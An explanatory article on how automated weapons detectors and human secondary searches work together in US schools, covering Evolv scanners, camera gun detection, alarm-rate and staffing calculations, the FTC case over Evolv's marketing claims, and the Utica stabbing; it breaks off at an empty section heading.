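# Human secondary screening as a safeguard when automated detectors are trusted too much

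## How a detector and a human check work together

In two-stage screening, a machine checks every person, bag or image in a large group for something rare and dangerous, and human screeners then look more closely at some of them. Airports use this method for luggage, customs services use it for cargo, and some breast-screening programmes have begun to use it for mammograms. In the last few years, many American schools have installed weapons detectors at their doors for this kind of screening.

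The *primary detector* is the automated system that scans every person, bag or image first. *Secondary screening* is the human check that follows, such as a search, a pat-down or a review of an image. It is needed because detectors make mistakes, but it takes staff and time, and manufacturers often promise that their detectors will reduce the need for it. A school that searches less because its detector has a good reputation risks *over-trust*, which means relying on a detector more than its tested performance justifies.

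### One student's way in

*Evolv Screening Detection*, a web page from the Indiana school district MSD Washington Township, explains the district's screening routine to parents. Students arriving at the high school take laptops and large binders with metal spines out of their bags, hand them to a school official, and walk between the two freestanding pillars of an Evolv Technology scanner. If the scanner doesn't sound an alert, the official returns their things and they go to class.

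When the scanner detects a possible threat, it raises an *alarm*, and a tablet shows staff a photograph of the student with a red box around the part of her body or bag where the software located the object. She takes off her backpack and walks through again. If there is a second alarm, an official takes her aside and uses a hand-held detector to find what caused it. If the object is on the banned list, staff confiscate it. If it is an umbrella, a metal candy tin or a glasses case, all of which the district says can cause alarms, they return it and she goes to class.

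Districts run the human check differently. Prince William County Public Schools, in Virginia, sends the student to an area away from the lanes, where staff may use a hand-held device or pat her down. The people who run its lanes include teachers and other employees who volunteer, arrive 45 minutes before the bell and receive a stipend. In Commerce, Texas, where the district uses another maker's walk-through detector, the CEIA OPENGATE, staff may simply ask the student to identify the object or take it out, according to KETR's *Commerce ISD rolls out weapons detection as part of $500,000 security overhaul* (2026). When nobody can explain an alarm, another district's rules, LJSD's *AR 5145.12 Search and Seizure*, provide for a search for weapons only, done in a private area by a staff member of the student's gender with a second employee present.

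### How a walk-through scanner raises an alarm

Evolv's main walk-through product, Evolv Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), from the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection agency), describes the fields as a way to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. Machine-learning software, which is trained on examples instead of given a rule for every item, then classifies each object to separate likely weapons from phones, keys and wallets. A conventional metal detector responds to almost any metal, so people have to empty their pockets. With a scanner that classifies objects, most students can keep their pockets full.

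The software may raise an alarm over a harmless object that resembles a weapon, or it may class a real weapon as harmless. The *hit rate* is the share of real threats that set off an alarm; the rest are misses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless people, bags or images that set one off.

Staff can adjust the detector's *sensitivity setting*, the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Higher sensitivity brings more detections and more false alarms. Schools deal with the false alarms every morning, in queues and in searches that find only harmless items such as notebooks, so they have a constant reason to turn the sensitivity down. In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026), an Education Week article, school-safety consultant Kenneth Trump warned that schools that do so risk missing the guns and knives they bought the detector to find. Prince William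 County chose its settings together with Evolv and tells parents that it opted for ones that limit false alarms. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2024 that Express produced false alarm rates of up to 50 percent at the settings that detected weapons more reliably. Evolv settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

The false alarm rate is easily confused with the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms caused by a real threat. Prince William County states that nine percent of the alarms from Evolv systems prove false on inspection. Taken literally, this is a positive predictive value of 91 percent, or about ten prohibited items in every eleven alarms. If nine percent were instead the false alarm rate, a school with 2,000 harmless students would have to search about 180 of them every morning. The county cites no test for its number, and the precautions that other districts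 take with school supplies give reason to doubt the literal reading. Blad reports that Charlotte-Mecklenburg, in North Carolina, has students hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through so that staff can tell more easily what set off the sensors.

A high positive predictive value is hard to reach when the *base rate*, the share of people screened who carry a real threat, is low, and in schools it is very low. Evolv says its products screen about one million people a day in education, and that its school customers' systems tagged more than 8,000 firearms and knives in the first half of 2026. Assuming about 100 school days in that period, the systems tagged roughly one weapon for every 12,000 people scanned. This is a crude estimate based on the company's own counts, and it leaves out every weapon the scanners missed.

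### How a camera system raises an alarm

Camera systems scan for guns in plain view, usually through security cameras the school already owns. Students do not have to stop or hand anything over, and they may not know that software is analyzing the footage.

Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes detection in three steps. The software finds a human body in the video. At the same time, it searches the area near the body for anything resembling a firearm and marks other objects as possible false positives. It then tracks the body and object across frames to judge whether someone is brandishing a gun. A person then checks the detection. According to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification*, this reviewer receives a full still image, a close-up of the suspected gun, a short video clip and a map. The reviewer may work at one of Omnilert's monitoring centres, on the school's security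 team or for an outside firm, and can call the police, lock doors and send mass notifications from the same screen.

ZeroEyes, a competitor, sends every detection to its own operations centre, which it staffs around the clock with former police officers and soldiers. According to ZeroEyes (2026), an analyst checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who else might be at risk, and looks at any other camera angles. The company says this takes as little as three to five seconds. If the analysts confirm a gun, they contact 911 and the school's security staff.

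The camera reviewer does the same job as the official with the hand-held detector, but checks an image instead of a backpack. A false alarm at a walk-through scanner ends in a bag search, while one that a camera reviewer passes on can bring armed police to a student who has no gun.

### Three protocols and the errors they can catch

A district that has bought a detector still has to decide whom its staff will search. There are three basic answers. All three appeared in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2320/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), since repealed, which let airports choose between methods of screening passengers and their cabin bags.

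An airport could search everyone by hand. Because the search does not depend on an alarm, it can find a weapon that a detector would have missed or clear a person whom the detector would have wrongly flagged. A specialist from Britain's National Protective Security Authority writes in City Security Magazine's *High Footfall Screening* that manual searches can be very effective, but that pressure to keep people moving and the strain of repeating one task quickly can make them significantly less effective.

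Airports that used walk-through metal detectors had to search passengers who set off the alarm and continuously search a random selection of those who did not. The second search is a *random secondary check*, a human check of a randomly chosen share of the people or bags that the detector cleared. It can catch misses only in proportion to the share searched, so if staff search one cleared person in ten, they can expect to reach about one in ten of the weapons that got through. For cabin bags under conventional X-ray, the regulation required hand searches of at least 10 percent. That minimum included bags the X-ray operator had found suspicious, so the purely random share could be smaller.

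At airports with high-definition X-ray machines, staff needed to open only the bags that concerned the operator. The regulation allowed this only if the machines ran software that projects images of fictitious weapons into pictures of real bags and tells operators at once whether they noticed. At a checkpoint with an automated detector, the equivalent is an *alarm-only protocol*, under which people check only what the detector has flagged. It takes the least staff time of the three, and the school districts above base their written routines on it.

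An alarm-only protocol can correct false alarms but not misses, because staff search a student only after an alarm. A student whose weapon sets off no alarm never reaches the person with the hand-held detector. Training searchers better or adding a second employee to the room does not change this. Camera systems have the same limitation. ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection* says that, to protect privacy, people review images only when the software has detected a possible firearm. An analyst therefore never sees a gun that the software fails to detect.

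Some school screening routines involve chance but no random secondary check. Commerce sends every student through the detector on some days and a random selection on others, and its police chief told KETR that the unpredictability is deliberate. Clark County School District, in Nevada, has rules for searching every third or every fifth student who arrives at a school, with the interval drawn at random, but this search does not follow a scan. Both practices may deter someone from bringing a weapon, but neither gives a second look to people whom a detector has just cleared. The British specialist would rather a site screen everybody for the most dangerous items than pick people at random, and adds that no search process can eliminate risk.

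Psychologists who study how people work with automated warnings distinguish between *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, and *reliance*, which is taking no precaution when there is none. An official complies by searching a flagged student and relies by letting a student through after a silent scan. Under an alarm-only protocol, the district makes reliance a rule rather than an individual habit. That may be reasonable if the detector's hit rate is high enough, but staff can't learn the hit rate from daily screening. They discover a false alarm within minutes, when somebody opens the bag, but they learn of a miss only if the weapon turns up later in the day.

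A district can find out more by running a *covert test*, in which an authorised tester carries a test item through the checkpoint without the staff knowing. Otherwise it largely depends on outside tests and on *vendor representations*, which are any statements by the seller about what the detector can do, in advertising, sales talks, manuals or contracts. In advertising quoted by Ferguson, Evolv promised screening without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets". Such a claim describes convenience, but a buyer can easily take it to mean that the detector needs little human checking.

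### How many schools use them

Nobody has a full count of schools using AI weapons detection, and Blad notes that no federal agency tracks it. The latest federal figures on older equipment are from the 2021–22 school year, when 6.2 percent of high schools and 4.2 percent of middle schools reported daily metal detector checks.

The best recent indication is a survey that the EdWeek Research Center ran from 25 March to 5 May 2026. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 25 percent of respondents said their district or school used AI-enabled camera monitoring to detect threats or fights, and 21 percent said it had passive screening systems that identify weapons without metal detectors. EdWeek calls the survey nationally representative, but only 157 of its 753 participants (116 district leaders and 41 principals) answered this question, so sampling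 error alone is six or seven percentage points either way. The answers also mix whole districts with single schools, and the camera category includes software that detects fights as well as software that detects guns. The figures therefore support only a rough estimate, such as "around a fifth" for walk-through scanners.

Company figures also suggest wide use. Evolv lists more than 1,900 school buildings. ZeroEyes, whose customers also include businesses and public agencies, reports 4,659 notifications to customers in 2026 through October. These numbers could rise quickly if more states mandate the technology. In March 2026, at least three states, Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island, were considering bills that would require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools.

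## How detector performance sets the number of searches

Before hiring anyone to search students, a district can estimate how many searches its detector will cause from four figures: the number of people entering (N), the base rate (b), the hit rate (H) and the false alarm rate (F).

Out of N people, bN carry a real threat, and the detector raises an alarm on a share H of them. The remaining (1 − b)N are harmless, and it raises an alarm on a share F of those. Together that makes

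alarms = N[bH + (1 − b)F]

Suppose 10,000 students arrive and one has a weapon. A detector with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent would produce, on average, 0.9 true alarms and about 500 false ones. A detector with the same false alarm rate that missed every weapon would also produce about 500 alarms. When threats are this rare, the number of searches depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, so staff can't judge from the length of the search queue whether the detector finds weapons.

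Under an alarm-only protocol each alarm leads to one search, so the number of people a checkpoint needs for searching is

searchers = alarms × seconds per search ÷ seconds in the arrival period

### The morning searches in Baltimore

At a city council hearing in January 2026, officials said Baltimore City Public Schools had 53 Evolv scanners in 27 high schools, under a four-year contract worth $5.5 million. According to WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school*, the scanners processed about 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30 percent of those set off an alarm. Most alarms came from harmless things such as glasses cases, laptops and water bottles.

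WCBM, a local radio station, attributes these figures to "a pilot program", but they are very unlikely to come from the six-school trial that the district ran before it bought the scanners. That trial recorded about 73,000 scans in total, and 14,000 entries a morning would reach that number in just over five days. The figures more likely describe the 27 schools.

Baltimore City and surrounding Baltimore County have separate school systems with different detectors. The city uses Evolv's walk-through scanners. The county uses Omnilert's camera software, and police there drew guns on a student after the software flagged his bag of chips as a gun, The Baltimore Banner reported. News stories sometimes cover both school systems together, and a quick reader could easily take them for one. For example, a story carried by ArcaMax put the city's account of its human checks next to the county incident.

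Thirty percent of 14,000 is 4,200 alarms a morning, or 156 a school if they are spread evenly. The district has not said how long a search takes or how long students take to arrive, so both have to be assumed. Forty-five minutes is a plausible arrival period. Evolv quotes a customer, Cape Fear Community College in North Carolina, whose secondary checks take 10 to 15 seconds, but that testimonial is about audiences arriving for shows, who carry less than students do. A routine like MSD Washington Township's, which includes a second walk through the scanner, could easily take a minute.

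| Alarm rate | Searches per school | Searchers needed at 15 seconds each | Searchers needed at 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 156 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 26 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The 5 percent in the lower row is the alarm rate that Evolv gives for one school at a medium sensitivity setting. If a search takes a minute, a district that expects this rate will put one searcher in each school, and one that expects Baltimore's rate will put four. Across 27 schools, that is 27 searchers or 108. If a search takes 15 seconds, one searcher per school is enough at either rate. If a seller promises few alarms and quick searches, a buyer can therefore cope much more easily with one of those promises being wrong than with both. A school that planned for 5 percent and got 30 percent would have one person for 156 searches, with about 17 seconds for each.

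These are averages, and real schools would need more searchers. Baltimore's largest high school, Mergenthaler, enrols nearly 2,000 students. If nearly all of them came in one morning, a 30 percent alarm rate would mean almost 600 searches, and at a minute each the school would need about 13 searchers. The district's 53 scanners average about two per school. If a school puts them at different doors, an idle searcher at one can't help with the queue at the other.

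The 30 percent alarm rate may also depend partly on how well students follow the rule about taking out certain items and how firmly staff enforce it. When the district was adopting the system, Government Technology reported that students had to take out glasses cases, binders, laptops and umbrellas before walking through. Some of these objects were still causing most of the alarms at the time of the hearing. Another district using the same scanner with a different routine may therefore have a different alarm rate.

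### How many alarms are worth a search

The same two groups give the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reports that an earlier school trial in Baltimore produced more than 17,500 alarms from more than 73,000 scans and found 10 weapons. These figures give a rough alarm rate of 24 percent and a positive predictive value of about 0.06 percent, or one weapon in 1,750 alarms. The article, citing the district's communications director, gives the share of alarms that found weapons as 1 percent, but that would have meant about 175 weapons, which does not fit the other numbers.

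At one weapon per 1,750 alarms, someone who handled all 156 daily alarms at an average Baltimore school would find a weapon about once every eleven school days. If four people shared the work equally, each would go about 45 school days between finds, which would make it hard to keep searching carefully.

The trial found one weapon for every 7,300 scans. Evolv's national rate is lower, at about one in 21,600, based on the company's count of more than 8,000 firearms and knives among more than 173 million education visitors in the first half of 2026. This is a better estimate than the earlier figure of one in 12,000, because the total suggests that the company's million people a day is an average over all days, including weekends. The Baltimore and national figures count only weapons found, so they give bH, not b.

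These numbers add to the doubt about Prince William County's statement that nine percent of Evolv alarms are false. If weapons were as rare there as in Baltimore, where one was found per 7,300 scans, the scanner could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless student in 74,000. In Baltimore, it did so on nearly one in four. The statement could still be true if the county counts alarms for many banned items other than weapons as correct, but then we can learn little about weapons from it.

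New York City tested Evolv scanners in 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024, and the police later released a four-sentence statement on the results. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* cites the statement's figures of 2,749 scans over 30 days and 118 false positives, "a rate of 4.29%". CBS News reports that police recovered 12 knives and no guns.

The scanner raised 130 alarms. If all 12 knives were real threats, its positive predictive value was 12 ÷ 130, or about 9 percent, though with so few alarms the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. But NBC Chicago reported that the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry, such as pocket knives. A permitted pocket knife is not a threat under the transit system's rules, however accurately the scanner detected it. If half of the knives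 were legal, the positive predictive value was under 5 percent. If all 12 were legal, it was zero, and the false alarm rate was 4.7 percent instead of 4.3 percent. The scanner would have behaved the same way in each case, and a school that bans every blade could fairly count all 12 as correct alarms.

The trial also produced two different "false positive rates". The police divided the 118 false alarms by all scans and got 4.29 percent. A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, divided them by the 130 total alarms and reported 90 percent. Both calculations are correct. The police figure is close to the false alarm rate, which a planner needs for staffing. The commentary's figure is 100 percent minus the positive predictive value, which is how often a searcher should expect to find nothing after an alarm. Anyone comparing detectors needs to know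 which rate a seller or critic is using.

If knives count as weapons, an alarm in the subway was much more likely to mean a weapon than an alarm in Baltimore's schools, mostly because more of the people scanned were armed. Police found a knife on one rider in 229, about 32 times the rate at which the Baltimore trial found weapons, while the subway's false alarm rate was five to six times lower. If a seller quoted the subway's 9 percent to a school, the school would not get that rate, even with the same scanner at the same setting, because so few of its students are armed.

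The subway figures can't show how well the scanner finds guns. If one rider in several thousand carries a gun, 2,749 scans will probably include no guns, and the result would be the same whether the scanner would have caught one or missed it. The figures also can't show how many officers such a checkpoint needs because, as ABC News noted, the police statement didn't give the length of each screening or the number of officers at the scanners.

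Schools elsewhere report less precise numbers that are consistent with Baltimore's. Records that NBC Chicago obtained from Rockford, Illinois, show five knives found at its high schools and hundreds of false alarms on laptops. Even if "hundreds" means only 200, at most about 2 percent of the alarms were real.

### What a higher setting costs

A district can change its alarm rate by adjusting the scanner's sensitivity. Evolv Express has seven sensitivity levels, from A to G. In a 2026 sales document, Evolv describes a school with an alarm rate of about 5 percent at level D, where students passed their laptops around the scanner instead of carrying them through. The company estimates that the rate would have been 27 percent at level E, 43 percent at F and 60 percent at G.

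Evolv gives no hit rates for these levels, although a higher hit rate is the reason to choose a higher level. The hit rates in the table below are illustrative and come from a standard model in which the detector gives every person a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Harmless people's scores form one bell curve, and armed people's scores form another with a higher average. If the two averages are two standard deviations apart, the hit rate is H = Φ(2 + Φ⁻¹(F)), where F is the false-alarm rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap of two is assumed, not measured from any Evolv product. The searches are for an average Baltimore school, with 519 entries a morning and one minute per search.

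| Level | Alarm rate given by Evolv | Illustrative hit rate | Searches | Searchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 64% | 26 | 0.6 |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 92% | 140 | 3.1 |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 97% | 223 | 5.0 |
| G | 60% (estimate) | 99% | 311 | 6.9 |

Both rates rise together because lowering the threshold lets in more scores from both curves. As the threshold falls, each additional search also adds less detection. In this example, going from D to E adds 114 searches and 28 percentage points of detection, while going from F to G adds 88 searches and two points. A different gap between the curves would change the hit rates but not this pattern. A real district would need someone to measure the hit rate at each level to place its own scanner on such a curve.

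The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made the same trade in screening checked baggage, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer threats. The National Academies' *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* attributes the large number of false alarms to the priority the agency gave to detecting as many threats as possible.

Evolv makes a related argument to schools. It correctly warns that a system tuned to ignore dense everyday items may also miss some weapons. It also describes false alarms as "evidence that the system is looking for weapons", but they are weak evidence, because a detector that raised alarms at random would also produce many of them. A high false alarm rate is reassuring only if somebody has shown that the detector also has a high hit rate.

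A better detector or checkpoint layout can lower false alarms without lowering the hit rate. In the model, this moves the two curves further apart. Evolv sells eXpedite, an X-ray machine for bags, on the basis that scanning bags separately leaves the walk-through scanner with less clutter to sort and lets it run at a higher setting. At the school in the sales document, alarm rates after the change were 2 percent at level E and 6 percent at level F. But in the same year the school also replaced its first-generation scanner with a second-generation one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from moving the bags.

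Those rates also leave out alarms from the X-ray machine, for which Evolv had no figures at that school. At Byrnes High School in South Carolina, Evolv reports X-ray alarms on 1.5 percent of more than 336,000 bags. The walk-through scanners there cleared 90.7 percent of entrants, so about 9.3 percent set off an alarm. If every student brings one bag, that makes nearly 11 searches for every 100 students. That is far fewer than in Baltimore but about twice what a planner would expect from the 5 percent in the sales document.

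### What the searches achieve

More alarms are useful only if the searches that follow find the weapons. Let S be the chance that a search after an alarm finds the item. Let q be the share of cleared people whom staff search at random, and R the chance that one of these random secondary checks finds the item. A weapon can then be stopped in two ways. Either the detector catches it and the search finds it, with probability H·S, or the detector misses it, the carrier happens to be picked, and the random search finds it:

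share of threats stopped = H·S + (1 − H)·q·R

Under an alarm-only protocol, q is zero, so the second term disappears and the share stopped cannot exceed the hit rate. If staff randomly search a tenth of the people cleared at level D and find four-fifths of the weapons carried by those they search, the share stopped rises by about three percentage points. This requires about 49 extra searches a morning.

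If a school raises the sensitivity but keeps the same staff, each search gets shorter, which can lower S enough to reduce the first term even though the hit rate rises. With two searchers and 45 minutes, the school in the table has about three and a half minutes for each search at level D, 39 seconds at E and 17 seconds at G. If an unhurried search finds 95 percent of weapons, moving from D to E still stops more weapons unless S falls below about 66 percent, because the illustrative hit rate rises so much. Moving from E to G stops fewer weapons once S falls below about 88 percent, and cutting a search from 39 seconds to 17 could plausibly lower S that much.

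The detector's sensitivity setting and the number of searchers have to be decided together. Evolv says in its small print that the throughput of its scanners depends on the sensitivity settings and on how staff resolve the alarms.

### How airports size their search rooms

Baggage planners calculate the expected number of searches before construction begins. At a large US airport, checked bags ride a conveyor through an explosives scanner. If the scanner raises an alarm, an officer looks at the image. If the officer can't clear the bag, it goes to a room where other officers inspect it by hand. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* describes the false alarm rate as high and hand inspection as adding a great deal to the cost of screening.

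TSA's *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* (2015) set out formulas for the size of each stage. For the officers who look at images, the formula was

viewing stations = scanners × bags per hour × false alarm rate ÷ images per hour

In the worked example, three scanners process 505 bags an hour each, 20 percent of the bags set off a false alarm, and an officer can review 180 images an hour. That works out to 1.7 review stations, so the airport needs two. The calculation for school searchers is the same, but in seconds instead of hours.

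For the inspection room, the planner counts the alarmed bags that officers could not clear from the image and adds bags that never had a usable result. In TSA's example, officers fail to clear 40 percent of the alarmed bags, which leaves 8 percent of all bags. Another 4 percent arrive because the conveyor system lost track of them, and 1 percent because of scanner errors. Officers must therefore open 13 percent of the bags, and more than a third of these had no unresolved alarm. At 24.2 bags an hour for each inspection table, the airport needs nine tables. (TSA prints 8.86 before rounding, while its inputs give about 8.3, but the answer is nine either way.)

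The rules have since become simpler. TSA (2023) replaced version 7.0 of the guidelines with version 8.0 in March 2023, and Phoenix-Mesa Gateway Airport's *Basis of Design Report* (2024) applies the new version. The airport provides one viewing station for every scanner, including spares, and four inspection stations for every scanner in regular use on domestic flights. The rules no longer state an alarm rate, but the ratio of inspection stations to scanners implies one. The chosen scanner handles about 654 bags an hour and each inspection station about 21, so four stations can inspect 13 percent of the bags, the same share as in the 2015 example.

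Some airports now open far fewer bags. Airport Improvement (2026) reports that at one airport, nearly 95 percent of checked bags pass without any further screening and officers physically touch less than 1 percent. This means that staff clear at least four in five of the bags that set off an alarm by looking at an image. Most schools with walk-through scanners have no image-review stage. The tablet shows staff where on the student the object is, but usually not enough detail to recognize, for example, a glasses case, so the alarm leads to a search.

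Airport planners also allow for crowding. They estimate the number of bags, x, that will arrive in the busiest ten minutes of a busy day five years after opening, and build for x + 2√x because random variation will sometimes bring more than the average. Baltimore's 156 alarms a school come to about 35 in an average ten minutes. With the same allowance, the school should prepare for 46, and at a minute per search it would need five searchers instead of four. Even this is optimistic, because the allowance assumes that students arrive independently, and they come off buses forty at a time.

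The 20 percent in TSA's example is illustrative. The agency treats the official alarm rates as sensitive security information but gives them to planners on request. A school district has no comparable office to ask, so it has only the seller's figures or the results of its own trial, like Baltimore's.

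## How Evolv's claims shaped school search protocols

A district has to budget for staff to do searches before it has much experience with its scanner, so it relies heavily on what the seller says. Evolv's claims are unusually well documented because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company over them in November 2024. The two sides settled at once and no court ruled on the facts, so the FTC's statements about the scanner are allegations, except where someone has tested the same point.

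*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* (Cera and Koppelman) quotes the FTC's complaint, which accuses Evolv of implying that buyers need not choose between "a highly secure screening process and a seamless experience". A school that believed this could cut its human checks and expect to remain just as secure.

### What each claim let a buyer drop

The left column below lists claims that the FTC says Evolv made. The speed and labour figures come from a summary of the complaint by DataGuidance, a legal information service. The right column is an inference about what a buyer who believed each claim could leave out.

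| Evolv's claim, according to the FTC | Human step a buyer could drop |
|---|---|
| Visitors need not take harmless items out of pockets or bags | Collecting belongings and looking through every bag |
| The scanner detects all weapons | Random secondary checks of people it has cleared |
| It ignores harmless personal items | Most searches after alarms |
| It screens people ten times faster than metal detectors | Extra lanes and the staff who run them |
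| It cuts labour costs by up to 70 percent | As many as seven in ten checkpoint staff |
| An independent body has validated it | The district's own test |

Districts rarely publish the reasons for their search routines, so it is hard to prove that a particular claim led a school to drop a search. It is easier to see that schools that had expected few searches and little handling of belongings later had to add more of both.

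Evolv said students would not have to empty their pockets, as they do at a metal detector, or have their bags searched, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). Not searching every bag saves a lot of time, but it also removes a check that doesn't depend on the scanner. The school then searches only when the scanner raises an alarm, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

Schools later brought back some handling of belongings. Charlotte-Mecklenburg, for example, had students hold up their laptops at the scanner. The FTC says Evolv advised schools to install conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. These steps are meant to reduce false alarms, but they don't replace the old bag search, because nobody looks for weapons in the bags that the scanner clears.

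The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* (2023) quotes Peter George, Evolv's chief executive at the time, as saying that the company's systems "have the signatures for all the weapons that are out there". If the detectors really caught every weapon, random searches of cleared students would find none and would waste a school's time.

Evolv made a similar claim about its X-ray scanner for bags, which it advertised as "no longer requiring a trained operator to detect potential threats". heise online's *US regulator* reports the company's explanation that most conventional machines need someone to interpret the image, while its own shows red or green to indicate whether a person should search the bag. The operator of a conventional machine looks at every bag and may notice something suspicious without an alarm, but if staff see only a colour, nobody examines the bags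 marked green.

### What happened to the labour savings

The labour claim affected school budgets as well as search routines. The digital-rights group EFF says a typical Evolv contract costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, five times as much as traditional metal detectors. Savings on staff are an obvious way to justify the higher price. But a district that counts on those savings commits the money before it knows how often the scanners will raise an alarm, and the FTC says Evolv's contracts generally locked schools in for several years.

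Granite School District in Utah leases its scanners for $280,000 over four years and pays another $250,000 a year for security staff to run them, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Staff account for nearly 80 percent of the annual cost. For Granite to have achieved the full 70 percent saving on labor, metal detectors would have needed about $830,000 worth of staff a year. KSL doesn't report what staffing metal detectors would have cost, so Granite's figures don't disprove the claim.

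In Dorchester County, Maryland, records that Cera and Koppelman obtained show 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans over seven months. The alarm rate was 23 percent, close to the rate in Baltimore's school trial, so staff still had to handle nearly one entry in four by hand. They verified 123 of the alarms as actual weapons, a positive predictive value of about 0.4 percent.

Searches can also take staff away from other safety work. Vice reported that a principal in Charlotte-Mecklenburg called the day the scanners arrived "probably the least safe day". False alarms led to manual searches of almost every child, which occupied officers who would otherwise have watched the halls and other entrances.

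Claims about speed have the same weakness. Evolv has said that Express can process up to 3,600 people an hour, or one a second. At that speed, even a 5 percent alarm rate produces an alarm every 20 seconds, so the checkpoint's speed is limited by how quickly staff can search people.

### The stadium test that Evolv advertised

A district without its own test results might reasonably look for independent ones. Evolv offered a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a public body. In marketing material that Ferguson quotes, the company called the report "third party validation" by a "fully independent third party" that had stress-tested the product in a real-world environment.

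The BBC reports that in the 2021 test, testers took large knives through the scanner 24 times and it missed 42 percent of them, or ten. The sample is too small to estimate the miss rate precisely, but a single miss would contradict a claim to detect all weapons. The testers said Evolv should inform potential clients.

The FTC alleged that Evolv helped the centre design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative information from the report and sponsored luncheons at its conferences, without disclosing any of this to customers. The private results included the missed knives, but if the allegation is true, the report that customers saw left out negative findings. Whoever designs a test can influence the choice of items and the sensitivity setting, which largely determine the hit rate. A buyer therefore needs to know about the seller's part in a test, even though the seller may have good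 reasons to help set up its own machine.

The knife results became public after IPVM, a firm that analyses security equipment, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents and the BBC reported on them. IPVM accused Evolv of "colluding" with the centre to hide the failures. The FTC later used milder language, but Newsfile's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. f/k/a NewHold Investment Corp. Class Action Lawsuit*, a law firm's notice to investors, repeats IPVM's language.

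IPVM's report came out on 2 November 2022, two days after a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a knife that an Evolv scanner had apparently missed.

### Utica's return to metal detectors

Utica's school board spent $3.7 million on Evolv scanners for 13 schools in March 2022 and installed them over the summer. On 31 October, a student at Proctor High School stabbed 18-year-old Ehni Ler Htoo in a corridor. A person at the school who had watched the security footage told the BBC that the attacker had come in through the scanners that morning.

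The BBC gives the knife's length as more than nine inches, and the FTC gives it as seven. One figure may be for the blade and the other for the whole knife, but neither source explains its measurement.

The school then raised the sensitivity setting. This doubled the false alarm rate to 50 percent, according to KSL and Gizmodo, both citing the FTC's complaint. If so, the rate was about 25 percent before the stabbing, and staff now had twice as many harmless students to check.

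According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the high school decided in November 2022 to phase out the scanners, so the higher setting would have been in use for only a few weeks. The BBC reports that ten metal detectors replaced them. Education Week (2023) describes these as "airport style" and says that the school also added bag scanners and that students now take longer to get in. Utica's high school therefore returned to the slower kind of checkpoint that Evolv's advertising had presented as unnecessary.

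The district kept Evolv's scanners in its other 12 schools because it could not afford to replace them, superintendent Brian Nolan told the BBC. Staff in those schools later found three more knives on students. Nolan said they found each one through a tip, and that the students said they had walked through the scanners. A school that had stopped listening for such tips because it trusted the scanner would probably have missed these knives.

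Nolan also said the district's investigation had concluded that Evolv hadn't designed the system to detect knives. That conclusion goes too far, since the scanner caught 14 of 24 knives in the stadium test and schools elsewhere have found knives with it. But Evolv's press releases had listed knives among the weapons it could find without giving a detection rate, so a buyer could not tell whether the scanner would find nearly every knife or little more than half.

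Htoo sued in November 2023, saying that Evolv had misrepresented its technology and was responsible for his injuries. CBS News' *Security technology company Evolv, used by Pennsylvania school districts, comes under fire* reports that the district sued. IPVM's *School Responds, Sues Evolv* adds that the district was responding to the student's lawsuit, which by April 2024 had put Evolv, the district and the firm that installed the scanners in dispute with one another. The dispute shows how hard it is to assign responsibility for a missed weapon when one company makes the scanner, another installs it and a school runs it.

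It is unclear whether the lawsuit has ended. The legal-proceedings note in the quarterly report Evolv filed in August 2026 covers investor lawsuits and government inquiries but doesn't mention Utica. The case may be over, or the company may consider it too small to list.

### From fewer searches to more staff

Besides the Utica case, the FTC's complaint describes a scanner that missed an off-duty police officer's gun but raised an alarm over a student's lunchbox, Gizmodo reports. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged more generally that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

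In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. The FTC's press release says the purpose was "to reduce false positive rates", which is almost certainly a drafting error, because the next sentence says that Evolv expected more false alarms. The FTC's complaint, quoted by NBC Chicago, is clearer. It says that problems with misses and false alarms led Evolv to suggest options "such as a higher sensitivity setting and installation of conveyor belts". A headline on IPVM's website refers to a new "G" setting, probably the same one. Evolv's later sales document estimates a 60 percent alarm rate at level G.

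The FTC says Evolv warned users that the new setting would still miss some knives and might require additional staff. This nearly reversed the original labour claim, since a school that had bought the scanner to reduce staffing might now need more staff to find knives with it.

The FTC considered the term "weapons detection" misleading. In its complaint, which EFF quotes, the agency calls the contrast with metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metallic objects and harmless ones can set them off. This somewhat understates the difference, since the software does try to sort objects. But the name could easily lead staff to assume that the scanner has found a weapon whenever it sounds an alarm, and that anyone who doesn't set it off is unarmed.

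### What the settlement changed

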